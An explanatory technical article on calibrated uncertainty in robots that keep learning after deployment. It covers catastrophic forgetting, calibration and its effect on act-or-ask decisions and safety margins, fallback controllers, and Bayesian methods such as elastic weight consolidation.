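# Calibrated uncertainty in robots that keep learning after deployment

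## Robots that keep learning, and what calibrated confidence means

In continual learning, one model trains on data that arrive over time and change in distribution, without keeping all the old data. A robot that learns this way keeps changing after its makers have tested and installed it. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Calibration matters for these robots when a person or a control system has to decide how far to rely on one that has learned something since anyone last checked it.

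Most robots do not yet learn after deployment. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers usually train a humanoid robot's policy (the program that turns sensor readings into movements), freeze it, and leave it running for months or years while the surroundings, the tasks and the robot's own joints and sensors change. The limits of this practice showed early in warehouses, where the stock constantly changes. In *Robotics at Amazon*, a 2022 Amazon Science interview, the company's robotics AI director Siddhartha Srinivasa said its range was over 20 million items, with several hundred thousand more added every day.

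### What a fixed model does with a new product

Suppose a robot arm lifts packages off a conveyor. Its engineers trained its vision network on photographs of boxes, padded mailers and plastic bags, tested it, and installed it in January. In April, a supplier starts shipping detergent in soft refill pouches. The network has one output for each of the three kinds of package, and the usual last step of a classifier turns these outputs into probabilities that add up to 100%. Because there is no output for "something else", the network has to divide the 100% among box, mailer and bag when it processes an image of a pouch, and it may well assign 97% to bag. The arm then uses the grip that works for bags and drops the pouch.

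Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Srinivasa said that this shift often leaves a model "unreasonably overconfident", and his teams wrote watchdog programs to detect when incoming images no longer resembled the training images. The supermarket robot in *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) showed the same weakness on a small scale. It attempted 724 stocking operations and completed more than 98% of them. Every failed pick happened because the robot misidentified a product that had no dedicated recognition model.

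Some shifts do little harm, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compared 80 matched pairs of simulated household episodes, with one condition altered in the second episode of each pair. The robot's policy was a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It succeeded in 59 of the 80 unaltered episodes, 57 under the harshest lighting change, and none under the strongest blur. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six robot models under similar changes, and their average success rate was 58% with an altered camera viewpoint and 60% with an altered robot. The models' ranking on the unaltered tasks did not reliably predict which would hold up under the changes.

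### Why training on the new product alone makes things worse

Training the network only on a few thousand photos of pouches will teach it pouches, but it will very likely forget boxes, mailers and bags. This loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data is called catastrophic forgetting.

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts, and the same weights serve every class. Training on pouches adjusts them to reduce the error on pouches, and the pouch photographs give no measure of how much the error on boxes grows. van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, recount an early hope, from 1986, that the many small changes would mostly cancel out for the older tasks. Experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed instead that even a little training on new data erased much of what the network had learned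 from the old. The same network can learn both sets when the examples come mixed together, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity.

Modern robot models forget in the same way. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence*, trained a VLA model on ten simulated tasks one after another. It then scored 78% on the tenth task and 0% on each of the other nine. The same kind of model, trained on all ten together, averaged 89.6%. The result comes from one task order on one benchmark, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall to zero on nine tasks.

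Retraining from scratch on all the data avoids the problem, and companies often do it even though they have to keep that data and pay for a full training run each time. This is manageable for a company with large data centres, but mostly impractical for a robot that has to learn on its own processor, perhaps without a network connection.

### Three scenarios and three families of remedy

How hard it is to prevent forgetting depends on what the robot must work out for itself. In *Three types of incremental learning* (2022), van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias separate the cases by what the model has to infer:

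- **Task-incremental learning:** the model always receives the identity of the task. The warehouse software tells the arm whether it is clearing a conveyor or filling a shelf, so the arm can switch to a separate set of outputs.
- **Domain-incremental learning:** the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change. The packages are still boxes, mailers and bags, but they arrive in holiday printing or under new lamps.
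- **Class-incremental learning:** new answers appear, and the model must tell all of them apart without being given the task. The pouch belongs here. The arm has to distinguish it from a bag even though the two never appeared in the same round of training.

Remedies differ in where they keep the old knowledge. Replay stores some old examples and uses them again during later training, so the arm would rehearse a few hundred photographs of boxes while it learned pouches. Another approach gives each task its own part of the network, which later training leaves alone; the robot then needs to know, or guess, which part to use. A prior-based method, also called a regularisation method, keeps one network and no old examples. For each weight it holds the old value and an estimate of how much earlier skills depend on it, and it penalises movement away from that value, most heavily for the weights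 that matter most. In Bayesian terms, what the network learned before becomes the prior for the next round. (There are other families. One of them compares each input with a stored template for every class.)

Van de Ven and colleagues tested these methods on a toy problem, Split MNIST, in which images of handwritten digits arrive two digits at a time. In the task-incremental version, the model must identify which of two known digits an image shows. In the domain-incremental version, it must decide whether the digit is even or odd, and in the class-incremental version, which of all ten digits it is. Final accuracy was as follows.

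| Training method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (prior-based) | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% |
| Replay, 100 stored images per digit | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| All data together | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

A network that recognised only the last two digits would score about 20%, so in the class-incremental column the prior-based method prevented almost no forgetting. According to the same paper, this is probably because protecting old weights preserves the separate skills of telling 0 from 1 and 2 from 3, but never lets the network compare a 1 with a 2. Replay allows that comparison, but it still fell short on a harder set of 100 kinds of photograph, where it reached 37.6% in the class-incremental version, against 49.8% for training on everything together.

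This is awkward for robotics, because robots' limited hardware favours prior-based methods. Foster and Brintrup (2023), in *Towards Robust Continual Learning With Bayesian Adaptive Moment Regularization*, note that these methods store no old data and that their computation typically does not grow with the number of tasks, which suits machines that must learn in real time on limited hardware. Replay's demands on hardware grow as tasks accumulate. In the experiments by He and colleagues, a version that replayed raw recordings needed about 168 MiB of memory per task, and a compressed version needed about 96 MiB. A modern disk could easily hold either amount for ten tasks. Computation is probably the heavier burden, since replaying raw recordings means repeatedly passing old images through a very large network.

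The memory advantage of prior-based methods also shrinks as networks grow, because they store two extra numbers for each weight. At four bytes per number, this takes little memory for a small vision network but 16 GB for a whole VLA model with two billion weights, unless engineers train only a small add-on to the model.

Foster and Brintrup designed BAdam, a prior-based method, to do better on class-incremental problems, and they list calibrated uncertainty among its properties. Testing whether BAdam forgets less does not measure whether its uncertainty is calibrated.

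### Confidence, calibration and accuracy

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own prediction or action being right. Suppose the arm's retrained network assigns a package probabilities of 80% for pouch, 15% for bag and 5% for mailer. Its prediction is "pouch" and its confidence is 80%.

One package cannot show whether 80% was the right number. A thousand can. If the arm gathers 1,000 predictions made at 80% confidence and about 800 are correct, the network is calibrated at that level. Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, write the general condition as

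P(prediction is correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

A model is calibrated if, among all the cases where its confidence is c, the share it gets right is also c. It is overconfident if that share is lower than c.

Calibration is different from accuracy. A network that is right 60% of the time and gives 60% confidence is calibrated. It is a poor classifier, but a supervisor who reads its confidence knows how often to expect errors and can arrange for a person to check its work. A network that is right 95% of the time and gives 99.9% confidence is a much better classifier, but it is not calibrated. Its confidence implies one error in 1,000 packages, but it makes 50, so a warehouse that plans staffing or a safety margin around its confidence will prepare for too few errors.

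Calibration also depends on the mix of cases a model sees. Suppose the network gives 92.5% confidence to everything, and is right on 97% of familiar packages and 52% of pouches. If nine packages in ten are familiar, overall accuracy is 92.5% and the network passes a calibration test, but on pouches alone it is overconfident by 40.5 percentage points. If pouches then rise to three packages in ten, overall accuracy drops to 83.5% and the unchanged network is no longer calibrated.

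### Two kinds of uncertainty

A robot's confidence can be low because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the world or its sensors are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty). The two call for different responses, since more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty.

The pouch example shows both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the arm has tried to lift ten pouches and succeeded with eight. The best guess for its success rate is 80%, but with so few attempts, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 49% to 94%. The width of that interval reflects epistemic uncertainty. After 1,000 attempts with 800 successes, the interval narrows to between 77% and 82%. The arm will still drop about one pouch in five, because the liquid settles differently each time in a way the camera cannot detect. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, and another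 10,000 attempts would not reduce it.

Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric depends on the equipment. A force sensor in the gripper might detect how the liquid lies, and the arm could then learn part of the 20%. With the equipment fixed, high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect examples or ask a person, while high aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to change the grip or hand the pouches to someone else.

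### Every update makes a different model

A calibration test describes a network as it was on the day of the test. The result stays informative for a frozen network as long as its inputs stay similar, but when a network keeps learning, each update produces a model that nobody has tested. Amazon Science's *Robin deals with a world where things are changing all around it* reports that by 2022, key parts of the perception system in Amazon's package-sorting Robin arm were retraining automatically twice a week. The system's errors fell by a factor of ten in six months, but with updates that frequent, a calibration result might be out of date within days.

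Robin's training also depends on its confidence. The system automatically sends images with low confidence to people, who label them for the next round of training. Errors made with high confidence are not sent this way, so an overconfident network may not be trained on its worst mistakes unless something else catches them.

Updates can change confidence and accuracy by different amounts, and in either direction. In an example from Li and colleagues, a network's accuracy on cats falls over successive rounds of training, but its confidence falls much faster, leaving it underconfident. The forgetting measures common in continual learning track only accuracy, so they would miss that gap.

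The natural response is to test again after every update. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes such a loop: collect experience, update the policy away from the robot, check the new version on old and new tasks and against safety constraints, and release it only if it passes. Another survey, also titled *Physical AI* (2026), warns that the tests can become outdated too. An improved policy may reach situations that a simulator does not represent properly, so the simulator must be compared with physical trials again even if nobody has changed it.

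How practical it is to check a robot's calibration depends on how fast outcomes arrive. To check a claim of 99.9% confidence, one would want to see at least ten or so failures, which takes around 10,000 attempts. The Robin fleet handled well over a million items a day, so it could reach that number in a quarter of an hour, provided failures were recorded. A single household robot that did 50 jobs a day would need 200 days, and if it learned every night, each day's attempts would come from a different version of the robot.

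Evidence on whether continual learners stay calibrated comes from several sources. Mathematical theory can show how an ideal Bayesian learner would behave, under assumptions that real networks meet only roughly. Benchmark experiments can measure calibration after every update on thousands of labelled images, but a wrong prediction in these experiments has no physical consequences and doesn't affect what the camera sees next. Tests of robot policies, mostly in simulation, relate confidence to whether a movement succeeds, but they apply to learning robots only if the policy changes during the test. Trials on physical robots include the wear, glare and slipping that simulators miss, but they involve few attempts, which leaves success rates uncertain. For example, 40 successes in 50 attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 67% to 89%. Laws and safety standards establish what a manufacturer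 must test and document when a machine changes after sale, but a robot can satisfy them without anyone having checked its confidence against its results.

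## How a robot's safety depends on its confidence estimates

A wrong confidence estimate can cause harm only if a decision depends on it. Robots often rely on such estimates for two decisions. A robot may use its confidence to decide whether to act or ask a person for help, and a controller may use the uncertainty of a prediction to decide how far to keep a movement from a safety limit. In both cases, we can calculate how much harm a miscalibrated estimate can do with simple arithmetic.

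### Acting or asking for help

Let p be the package arm's confidence that its grip will hold, L the cost of a failure, and c the cost of asking a person, who for now always gets it right. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L and asking costs c, so the arm should act when

(1 − p)L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L.

Suppose a robot arm is assigned a loss of 5 for asking a question and 100 for bursting a pouch. It should then act without asking only when it is more than 95% confident that its grip will hold. If it reports 97% confidence, it will act, with an expected loss of 3 per action by its own estimate. But if its grip holds only 85% of the time, the average loss is 15, three times the loss from asking.

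With these values, underconfidence can add at most 5 to the expected loss per decision, compared with up to 95 for overconfidence. An arm that reports 0.90 but succeeds 99% of the time always asks, which gives a loss of 5 when acting would have an expected loss of 1. Some errors add no loss. An arm that reports 0.99 and succeeds 96% of the time is overconfident, but it is still right to act.

If the person helping can also make mistakes and succeeds with probability q, the expected loss from asking is c + (1 − q)L, and the threshold becomes q − c/L. A helper who is right 98% of the time lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.93.

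*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that an uncalibrated model can still be effective if it ranks actions correctly. Correct ranking is enough for a robot arm to pick the best of several grips, but not to decide whether to ask for help, because the arm makes that decision by comparing its confidence with a fixed threshold. Engineers could find a suitable threshold by trial. If they need grips to hold 95% of the time, and grips rated 0.99 do, they can set the threshold at 0.99. This is a form of calibration, and it works only until an update changes how the arm's confidence relates to its success.

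Calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions either. The network that gave 92.5% confidence to every package was right on 97% of familiar packages and 52% of pouches. If asking a question carries a penalty of 10, the confidence threshold for acting is 0.90, so the arm acts on every package. With one pouch in ten, its average penalty is 7.5 per package, compared with 10 if it asked about all of them. A network that could tell the two groups apart would ask only about pouches and reduce the average to 3.7. The first network lacks sharpness, which means making predictions as definite as the evidence allows. Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, argue that a model should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

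### Planning with a learned model

Confidence matters in a similar way when a robot plans several steps ahead. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In the model-based version, it also learns a model that predicts the outcome of each action, and uses it to compare plans. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 20% chance of one worth −1, so its average value is 0.6. If the model predicts the good outcome with only 60% probability, the robot will value the action at 0.2 and may choose a worse one.

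Malik and colleagues prove that if the model is calibrated, its estimate of a policy's value equals the true value. This holds on average over the situations the robot encounters under that policy, so errors in particular situations can still cancel out, as they did with the pouches.

The researchers tested the idea by adding a correction step to each round of learning. The learner held back part of its new data, compared its predicted probabilities with what had happened, and fitted a small function to reduce the difference. One test used sales records from a supermarket chain in Ecuador, where a planner ordered perishable stock for 100 products over three months. Without the correction, the planner's errors led it to order too little. The correction cut stockouts from 5.4% of the units shipped to 2.8%, but raised waste from 1.0% to 2.2%. The combined total of waste and unmet demand, which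 the planner was supposed to minimise, fell from 20,506 units to 16,793.

The correction helped most where the learner's assumptions were wrong. In tests where a simple algorithm repeatedly chose among options, the correction made almost no difference on two synthetic data sets, but it raised the reward on all four real ones, in one case from 208 to 604. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, the corrected learner needed half as many samples as the previous leading method. These experiments are good evidence that calibration can improve decisions, but they measured reward rather than accidents, and the robot's body and task stayed the same throughout.

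### Keeping a margin before a limit

A controller that has to respect a safety limit can allow a movement only if

predicted mean + β × standard deviation ≤ limit,

where the standard deviation expresses the uncertainty of the prediction and β sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose a mobile robot is driving towards a wall 2.3 m away, and its model predicts that it will stop after 2.0 m on average. With β = 2 and a reported standard deviation of 0.1 m, the sum is 2.2 m and the controller permits the movement. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the wall is three standard deviations beyond the mean, and the chance of a collision is about 0.1%.

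If the true standard deviation is 0.3 m, the wall is one standard deviation away and the chance of a collision is 16%. With the correct figure, the controller would have calculated a sum of 2.6 m and blocked the movement.

Underestimating the standard deviation by a factor of three therefore makes the actual risk more than a hundred times the estimated risk. At 50 such stops a day, the operators would expect a collision about every two weeks but would get about eight a day. An error in the mean can be just as dangerous. If worn brakes lengthen the average stop to 2.2 m, the chance of a collision is again 16%, even with a true standard deviation of 0.1 m.

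A threefold error is large but plausible. Kuleshov and Deshpande describe a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of single values. In a forecasting task, half of the true values fell outside its 90% intervals. If the errors were normally distributed, their actual spread was about 2.4 times the spread the network predicted.

Engineers could compensate with a larger β, but they would have to know roughly how wrong the network was. A larger β also makes the controller block some safe movements. With β = 4, it would block the stop even if the reported 0.1 m were correct.

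### What the mathematical guarantees assume

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, based a proof of safety on a margin of this kind. Their method starts with a controller that works near some goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright, and a Lyapunov function, whose value behaves like energy. If that value falls at every step, the system eventually settles at the goal. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and a standard deviation for each prediction, estimates how the system moves. The algorithm accepts a region as safe only if the Lyapunov value would fall from every state in it, even in the worst case within β standard deviations of the mean prediction. It then collects data at the points in that region where the model is most uncertain, and the safe region grows as the uncertainty shrinks.

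The proof needs several assumptions. A small change in state or action may cause only a limited change in the result. Someone has to supply the Lyapunov function and a safe starting controller. And the model has to be "well-calibrated" in a special sense: with high probability,

|true next state − predicted mean| ≤ β × standard deviation

for every state and every action, after every update, all at once. A model can pass an ordinary calibration test and still violate this condition in one corner of a warehouse. The theorem takes good uncertainty estimates as its starting point, and gives no method for getting them from a neural network.

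For Gaussian processes, Berkenkamp and colleagues give a β that is large enough, provided the unknown part of the dynamics is sufficiently smooth. They found this value too conservative in their experiment and set β to 2, so the high-probability condition applied to each state separately rather than to all states together. The initial model had the wrong mass and ignored friction, but the simulated pendulum never fell, and after 50 measurements the estimated safe region still lay inside the true one. The pendulum has only two state variables, angle and speed, and the grid of states on which the algorithm checks safety grows very quickly with each extra variable.

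For a robot in long use, the most troubling assumption is probably that the dynamics stay fixed. The theoretical analysis combines each new confidence interval with all earlier ones, so anything once classified as safe stays classified as safe. If the brakes wear, a stop that no longer works in April could still be classified as safe because of measurements from January.

Later work still depended on good uncertainty estimates. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the bounds from single steps to whole predicted trajectories in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and required every plan to end where a safe action is still available. Their guarantee also assumes a reliable statistical model. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart balancing a pole.

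### Control barrier functions and unfamiliar inputs

A control barrier function offers a quicker check. It is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive where the robot is safe and negative where it is not. The controller limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. If h is the distance to a couch and the controller lets it fall at a rate of at most h per second, the robot may approach at 0.5 m/s from 50 cm away, but only at 0.1 m/s from 10 cm.

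When the robot has to learn how it responds to commands, the effect of a command on h is uncertain. The controller therefore subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean predicted effect and checks whether the command still satisfies the limit. For a required probability of 95%, the multiple is about 1.64. This check works like the braking rule and fails in the same way if the standard deviation is too small.

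Ataei and Dhiman (2024), in *DADEE*, asked which kinds of neural network produce standard deviations good enough for this purpose. They first trained each method on noisy points from two stretches of a curve, and tested it on those stretches as well as in the gap between them and beyond their ends. Two of the methods had opposite weaknesses:

- **Anchored ensembles** train several networks from different random starting weights and use their disagreement as the uncertainty. This captures epistemic uncertainty, so it works fairly well on unfamiliar inputs. With plenty of data the networks come to agree, and the estimate shrinks towards zero even if the measurements are noisy.
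- **DEUP** trains a second network to predict the errors of the first. It learns the noise well where there are data, but has nothing to learn from elsewhere.

DADEE adds the two estimates. In a second experiment, a simulated wheeled robot circled a couch 20 times at each setting while it learned its own dynamics, retraining every 20 steps. The table gives the calibration error on the curve (lower is better) and the failure rate among steps where a safety condition was active, for two required probabilities of safety.

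| Method | Error, familiar inputs | Error, unfamiliar inputs | Failed steps, 60% required | Failed steps, 90% required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-dropout (randomly switches off parts of one network) | 0.285 | 0.510 | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Anchored ensembles | 0.491 | 0.196 | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| DEUP | 0.067 | 0.238 | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| DADEE | 0.066 | 0.080 | 4.3% | 0.3% |

A controller that ignored uncertainty failed on 24.2% of these steps, so even a poor estimate was much better than none. The evidence that better calibration reduces failures further is weaker. DADEE was far better calibrated than anchored ensembles on the curve, but at the 90% setting it failed on 0.3% of steps and the ensembles on 0.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. At 60% and 70%, the ensembles did better. All the failure rates at the 90% setting were well below the allowed 10%, because the margins were wide enough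 that moderate errors in the standard deviation did little harm.

In the simulation, the uncertainty was sometimes so large that no command satisfied the safety condition. Ataei and Dhiman then retrained the model on the same data and, if that did not help, scaled the uncertainty down until some command passed. Scaling it down keeps the robot moving, but it reduces the safety margin when the model's predictions are most uncertain. The guarantee also covers only one short step at a time, so a robot needs a longer-range planner to avoid driving into a dead end.

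Unfamiliar inputs are a bigger problem for hazards that nobody can write as an equation, such as spilling a drink or toppling a stack. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied safety filters that use a learned model to predict these hazards from camera images and override the robot when it is about to cause one. In one example, a simulated car had to avoid a region that no car entered in the training data. When the model predicted what would happen there, its images showed the car jumping to a safe place, so a filter that relied on them could let the car drive in.

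UNISafe trains an ensemble of predictors and treats strong disagreement among them as a failure to avoid, just like a spill. Conformal prediction, which uses past errors to choose a cutoff with a known error rate, sets how much disagreement is too much. Because the calibration data contain only familiar situations, the guarantee covers how often the filter correctly accepts familiar situations, not how often it catches unfamiliar ones. UNISafe was tested in simulation and on a real robot arm, including in the block-stacking game Jenga.

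*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that the filter can also be too cautious and keep a robot out of unfamiliar regions that are safe. The paper proposes adjusting the cutoff during use, based on the errors the robot makes.

### Safe learning when conditions change

According to *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most methods for safe reinforcement learning assume that the surroundings stay the same and that the designers know the safety limits in advance. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robots under changing conditions. Two running robots had to keep to a speed limit as they lost and regained legs, and an arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer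 without tipping a mug of coffee.

Safety violations rose when the task changed, even though the safety limits stayed the same. An arm trained with constrained policy optimisation, an established safe-learning method, tipped the mug more often when it switched from the tap to the button, and again when it returned to the button later. The robot had to relearn how to stay safe as well as how to do the task.

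Protecting old skills alone did not solve this. On the two-legged robot, an ordinary learner had an average violation score of 7,368. Adding elastic weight consolidation, the prior-based method from the digit experiments, lowered it to 6,423, a small change given how much the runs varied. Safe EWC, a new method that also subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward, lowered the score to 393. It also avoided the jumps in mug-tipping, but it completed only 14% of the arm's tasks, compared with 85% for constrained policy optimisation. No method in the comparison did well on safety, memory and the task itself in all three environments.

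None of these learners used an uncertainty estimate to set a safety margin, so the experiment cannot show whether better calibration would have prevented the violations. But it shows that a change can make a robot less safe without altering its safety rule. The test was also fairly forgiving, since the learners were told when the task changed and could break the limits in exchange for a penalty.

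Another approach is to adjust the limits on a robot's behaviour before conditions change. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a system that forecasts upcoming conditions and estimates how fast the learner can adapt. If safe adaptation would probably take too long, the system tightens the limits. In simulated motorway merging, it led to fewer violations than fixed limits did. The benefit depends on the quality of the forecasts, so an overconfident forecast could loosen a limit at the wrong moment.

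### The case for safeguards that ignore confidence

A robot's makers can avoid much of this trouble by using safety limits that don't depend on its confidence. In the braking example, suppose a separate controller caps the robot at half its speed. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the average stop falls from 2.0 m to 0.5 m. Even if the true standard deviation is 0.3 m, the wall is now six standard deviations beyond the average stopping point, so the robot's reported figure of 0.1 m makes no practical difference. However, each trip takes twice as long. A cap on force similarly limits how hard an arm can press on someone's hand, whether the arm's confidence is 60% or 99%.

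A fallback controller allows more speed. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) pairs a learning controller with a simpler one based on a physical model, whose behaviour can be verified mathematically. A third component monitors the robot's measured state. The safety index is defined to reach 1 at the edge of the safe region. On a real four-legged robot, the simple controller took over when the index reached 0.65, steered the robot back for at least ten control steps, and then returned control to the learning controller. Its actions also replaced the unsafe ones in the learner's training data.

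The learner had trained in simulation to walk at 0.6 m/s, and the real robot had to walk at 0.35 m/s on a different floor. Without the fallback, the robot broke its safety limits with the original controller and still broke them after 20 rounds of further learning. With the fallback, it stayed within them in the first 15-second round and in the later rounds that the paper shows. After 20 rounds with the fallback, or five minutes of walking, the learner could stay safe with it switched off.

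This is strong evidence that a learning robot can be safe without being calibrated. The switch depends on the robot's position and motion, not on the learner's confidence. If the fallback works, it protects people from a badly overconfident learner just as well as from a calibrated one. For hazards such as falling over or hitting a wall, it is probably a better first defence than any uncertainty estimate from a neural network.

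Safety still relies on assumptions about uncertainty, but they concern the fallback. The proof by Cao and colleagues requires a known bound on how quickly the error in the physical model can vary from state to state. Ice on the floor or an unusually heavy load could break that bound. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) criticise earlier designs for assuming that the fallback is safe, which becomes doubtful when the surroundings differ greatly from its model. Their design also switches to the fallback early, at an inner boundary, which leaves a buffer for the time that sensors, computers and motors take to respond. To choose the buffer's width, an engineer has to judge how wrong the model might be.

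*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that filters that replace unsafe actions mostly react after the learner has proposed one, and do not anticipate when changing conditions will make it hard to adapt safely. The robot also needs a safe fallback. An arm over an empty table can just stop, but a robot halfway down a staircase or holding a pan of hot oil may not be able to stop safely.

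The largest gap is in what these safeguards can measure. The four-legged robot's limits covered its height, speed and direction, which its sensors could track as numbers. Many serious mistakes would not show up in measurements like these. A robot could hand someone the wrong medicine, or put detergent among the drinks, while moving slowly, pressing gently and staying upright. It would break no limit on speed or force, so a fallback based on its motion would not take over. Unless something else checks the bottle, such as a barcode scanner, whether the robot stops to ask depends on how confident it is that it has recognised the bottle correctly.

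## How Bayesian learners resist forgetting and estimate uncertainty

Prior-based methods protect old skills by keeping important weights near their old values. A Bayesian learner estimates its uncertainty about each weight and holds the more certain weights closer to their old values. It can use the same uncertainty to estimate its confidence in a prediction. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), a survey, describes Bayesian inference and continual learning as inherently congruent, because Bayes' rule adds new evidence to old beliefs without discarding those beliefs. However, every method that applies the rule to a neural network has to approximate it.

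### The old posterior becomes the new prior

Let θ stand for all the weights of the package arm's network, D_A for its data on boxes, mailers and bags, and D_B for its later data on pouches. The learner starts with a prior, p(θ), which says how probable each setting of the weights is before any data arrive. After D_A it has a posterior, p(θ | D_A), which favours the settings that predicted the old labels well. When the pouches arrive, Bayes' rule gives

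p(θ | D_A, D_B) = p(D_B | θ) × p(θ | D_A) / p(D_B | D_A).

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability that the weights θ assign to the new labels. The second is the old posterior, now used as the prior. The denominator does not depend on θ. The robot can delete the old photographs because they enter the formula only through p(θ | D_A). Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* that this requires the old data to contain no further information about the new labels once the weights are known.

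Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = −log p(D_B | θ) − log p(θ | D_A) + constant.

The first term on the right is the loss that ordinary training on the pouches would minimise. The second is a penalty that is small for weights the old data made probable and large for other weights.

A network with a single weight w shows what the penalty does. Suppose it starts with a flat prior, which favours no value. Task A prefers w = 2 and has the loss (9/2)(w − 2)², where 9 is the curvature, a measure of how sharply the loss bends upward around its minimum. The posterior after task A is then a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1/9. Task B prefers w = 0 and has curvature 1, so its loss is (1/2)w². Training on task B alone would move w to 0 and raise the loss on task A from 0 to 18. The Bayesian learner minimises the sum

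(9/2)(w − 2)² + (1/2)w²,

whose slope, 9(w − 2) + w, is zero at w = 1.8. There the loss on task A is only 0.18. The curvatures add up to 10, so the new variance is 1/10 and the standard deviation is 0.32.

The inverse of the variance is called the precision. After task A the weight has a precision of 9, which sets both how strongly the penalty resists moving it and how uncertain the learner is about it. For normal distributions the general rule is

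new precision = old precision + curvature of the new loss,

and the new mean is the average of the old mean and the new task's preferred value, weighted by precision and curvature. Learning B before A gives the same answer, and so does learning both together. In this ideal case the learner loses nothing by deleting its old data.

The precision grows by the same amount whether or not the new data agree with the old. If w = −200 had fit task B best, the mean would have moved to −18.2, which fits neither task, and the variance would still have been 1/10. The calculation assumes, without testing it, that one value of w is right for both tasks.

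### The Laplace approximation and elastic weight consolidation

The posterior of a real network is not a normal distribution, and nobody can compute it exactly. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution fitted around one point, the weights θ* that training on task A arrived at. The slope of the loss is zero there, so a Taylor expansion leaves a quadratic term:

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*) + constant.

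H is the Hessian, a table of curvatures with an entry for every pair of weights. For a network with a million weights, that is a trillion entries.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, made this affordable with elastic weight consolidation (EWC). They kept only the diagonal of the table, one number per weight, and estimated it with the Fisher information F, which comes from the squared slopes that ordinary training already computes. Training on task B then minimises

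loss on B + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

A penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, and Fᵢ sets the strength of that pull. Most later work keeps the diagonal approximation of the Fisher matrix, although *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a richer approximation for image generators.

The multiplier λ affects how much uncertainty the learner reports. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, derives a penalty with the number of examples in task A in place of λ, while Kirkpatrick and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune. If λ were ten times too large in the one-weight example, the learner would give task A a precision of 90, settle at 1.98 and report a standard deviation of 0.10. It would forget less and appear three times as certain without having seen more data.

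Huszár also found an error that appears with the third task. EWC as first described adds one spring per task, anchored at the network's weights after that task. But the weights after task B already reflect the pull of task A, so task A counts twice. Suppose a task C, like task B, prefers w = 0 with curvature 1. The correct weight for all three tasks is 18/11, or 1.64, but EWC, with springs at 2 and 1.8, stays at 1.8. A single spring at the latest weights, with the summed precision, gives the correct weight and needs less storage. In practice the error may do little harm. In *Variational Continual Learning*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017) compared EWC with a diagonal Laplace method that avoids the error, and EWC was slightly more accurate (84% versus 82%) after ten tasks with scrambled digits.

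Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their variance estimates by adding noise to the weights of a network that played the video game Breakout. Noise that was smaller for weights with high Fisher values did less damage than uniform noise, so the estimates identify important weights. However, noise confined to directions with a Fisher value of zero, which should have had no effect, did as much damage as the noise shaped by the Fisher values. The researchers concluded that EWC probably "under-estimates parameter uncertainty". Yet the posterior variance in those directions seems to be too large, because a Fisher value of zero implies that the weights can vary without limit, and varying them did damage. Huszár warns that with limited data the Laplace approximation tends to make the opposite error and understate the spread of the posterior. If both errors occur in one network, rescaling all the variances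 by a single factor cannot correct them.

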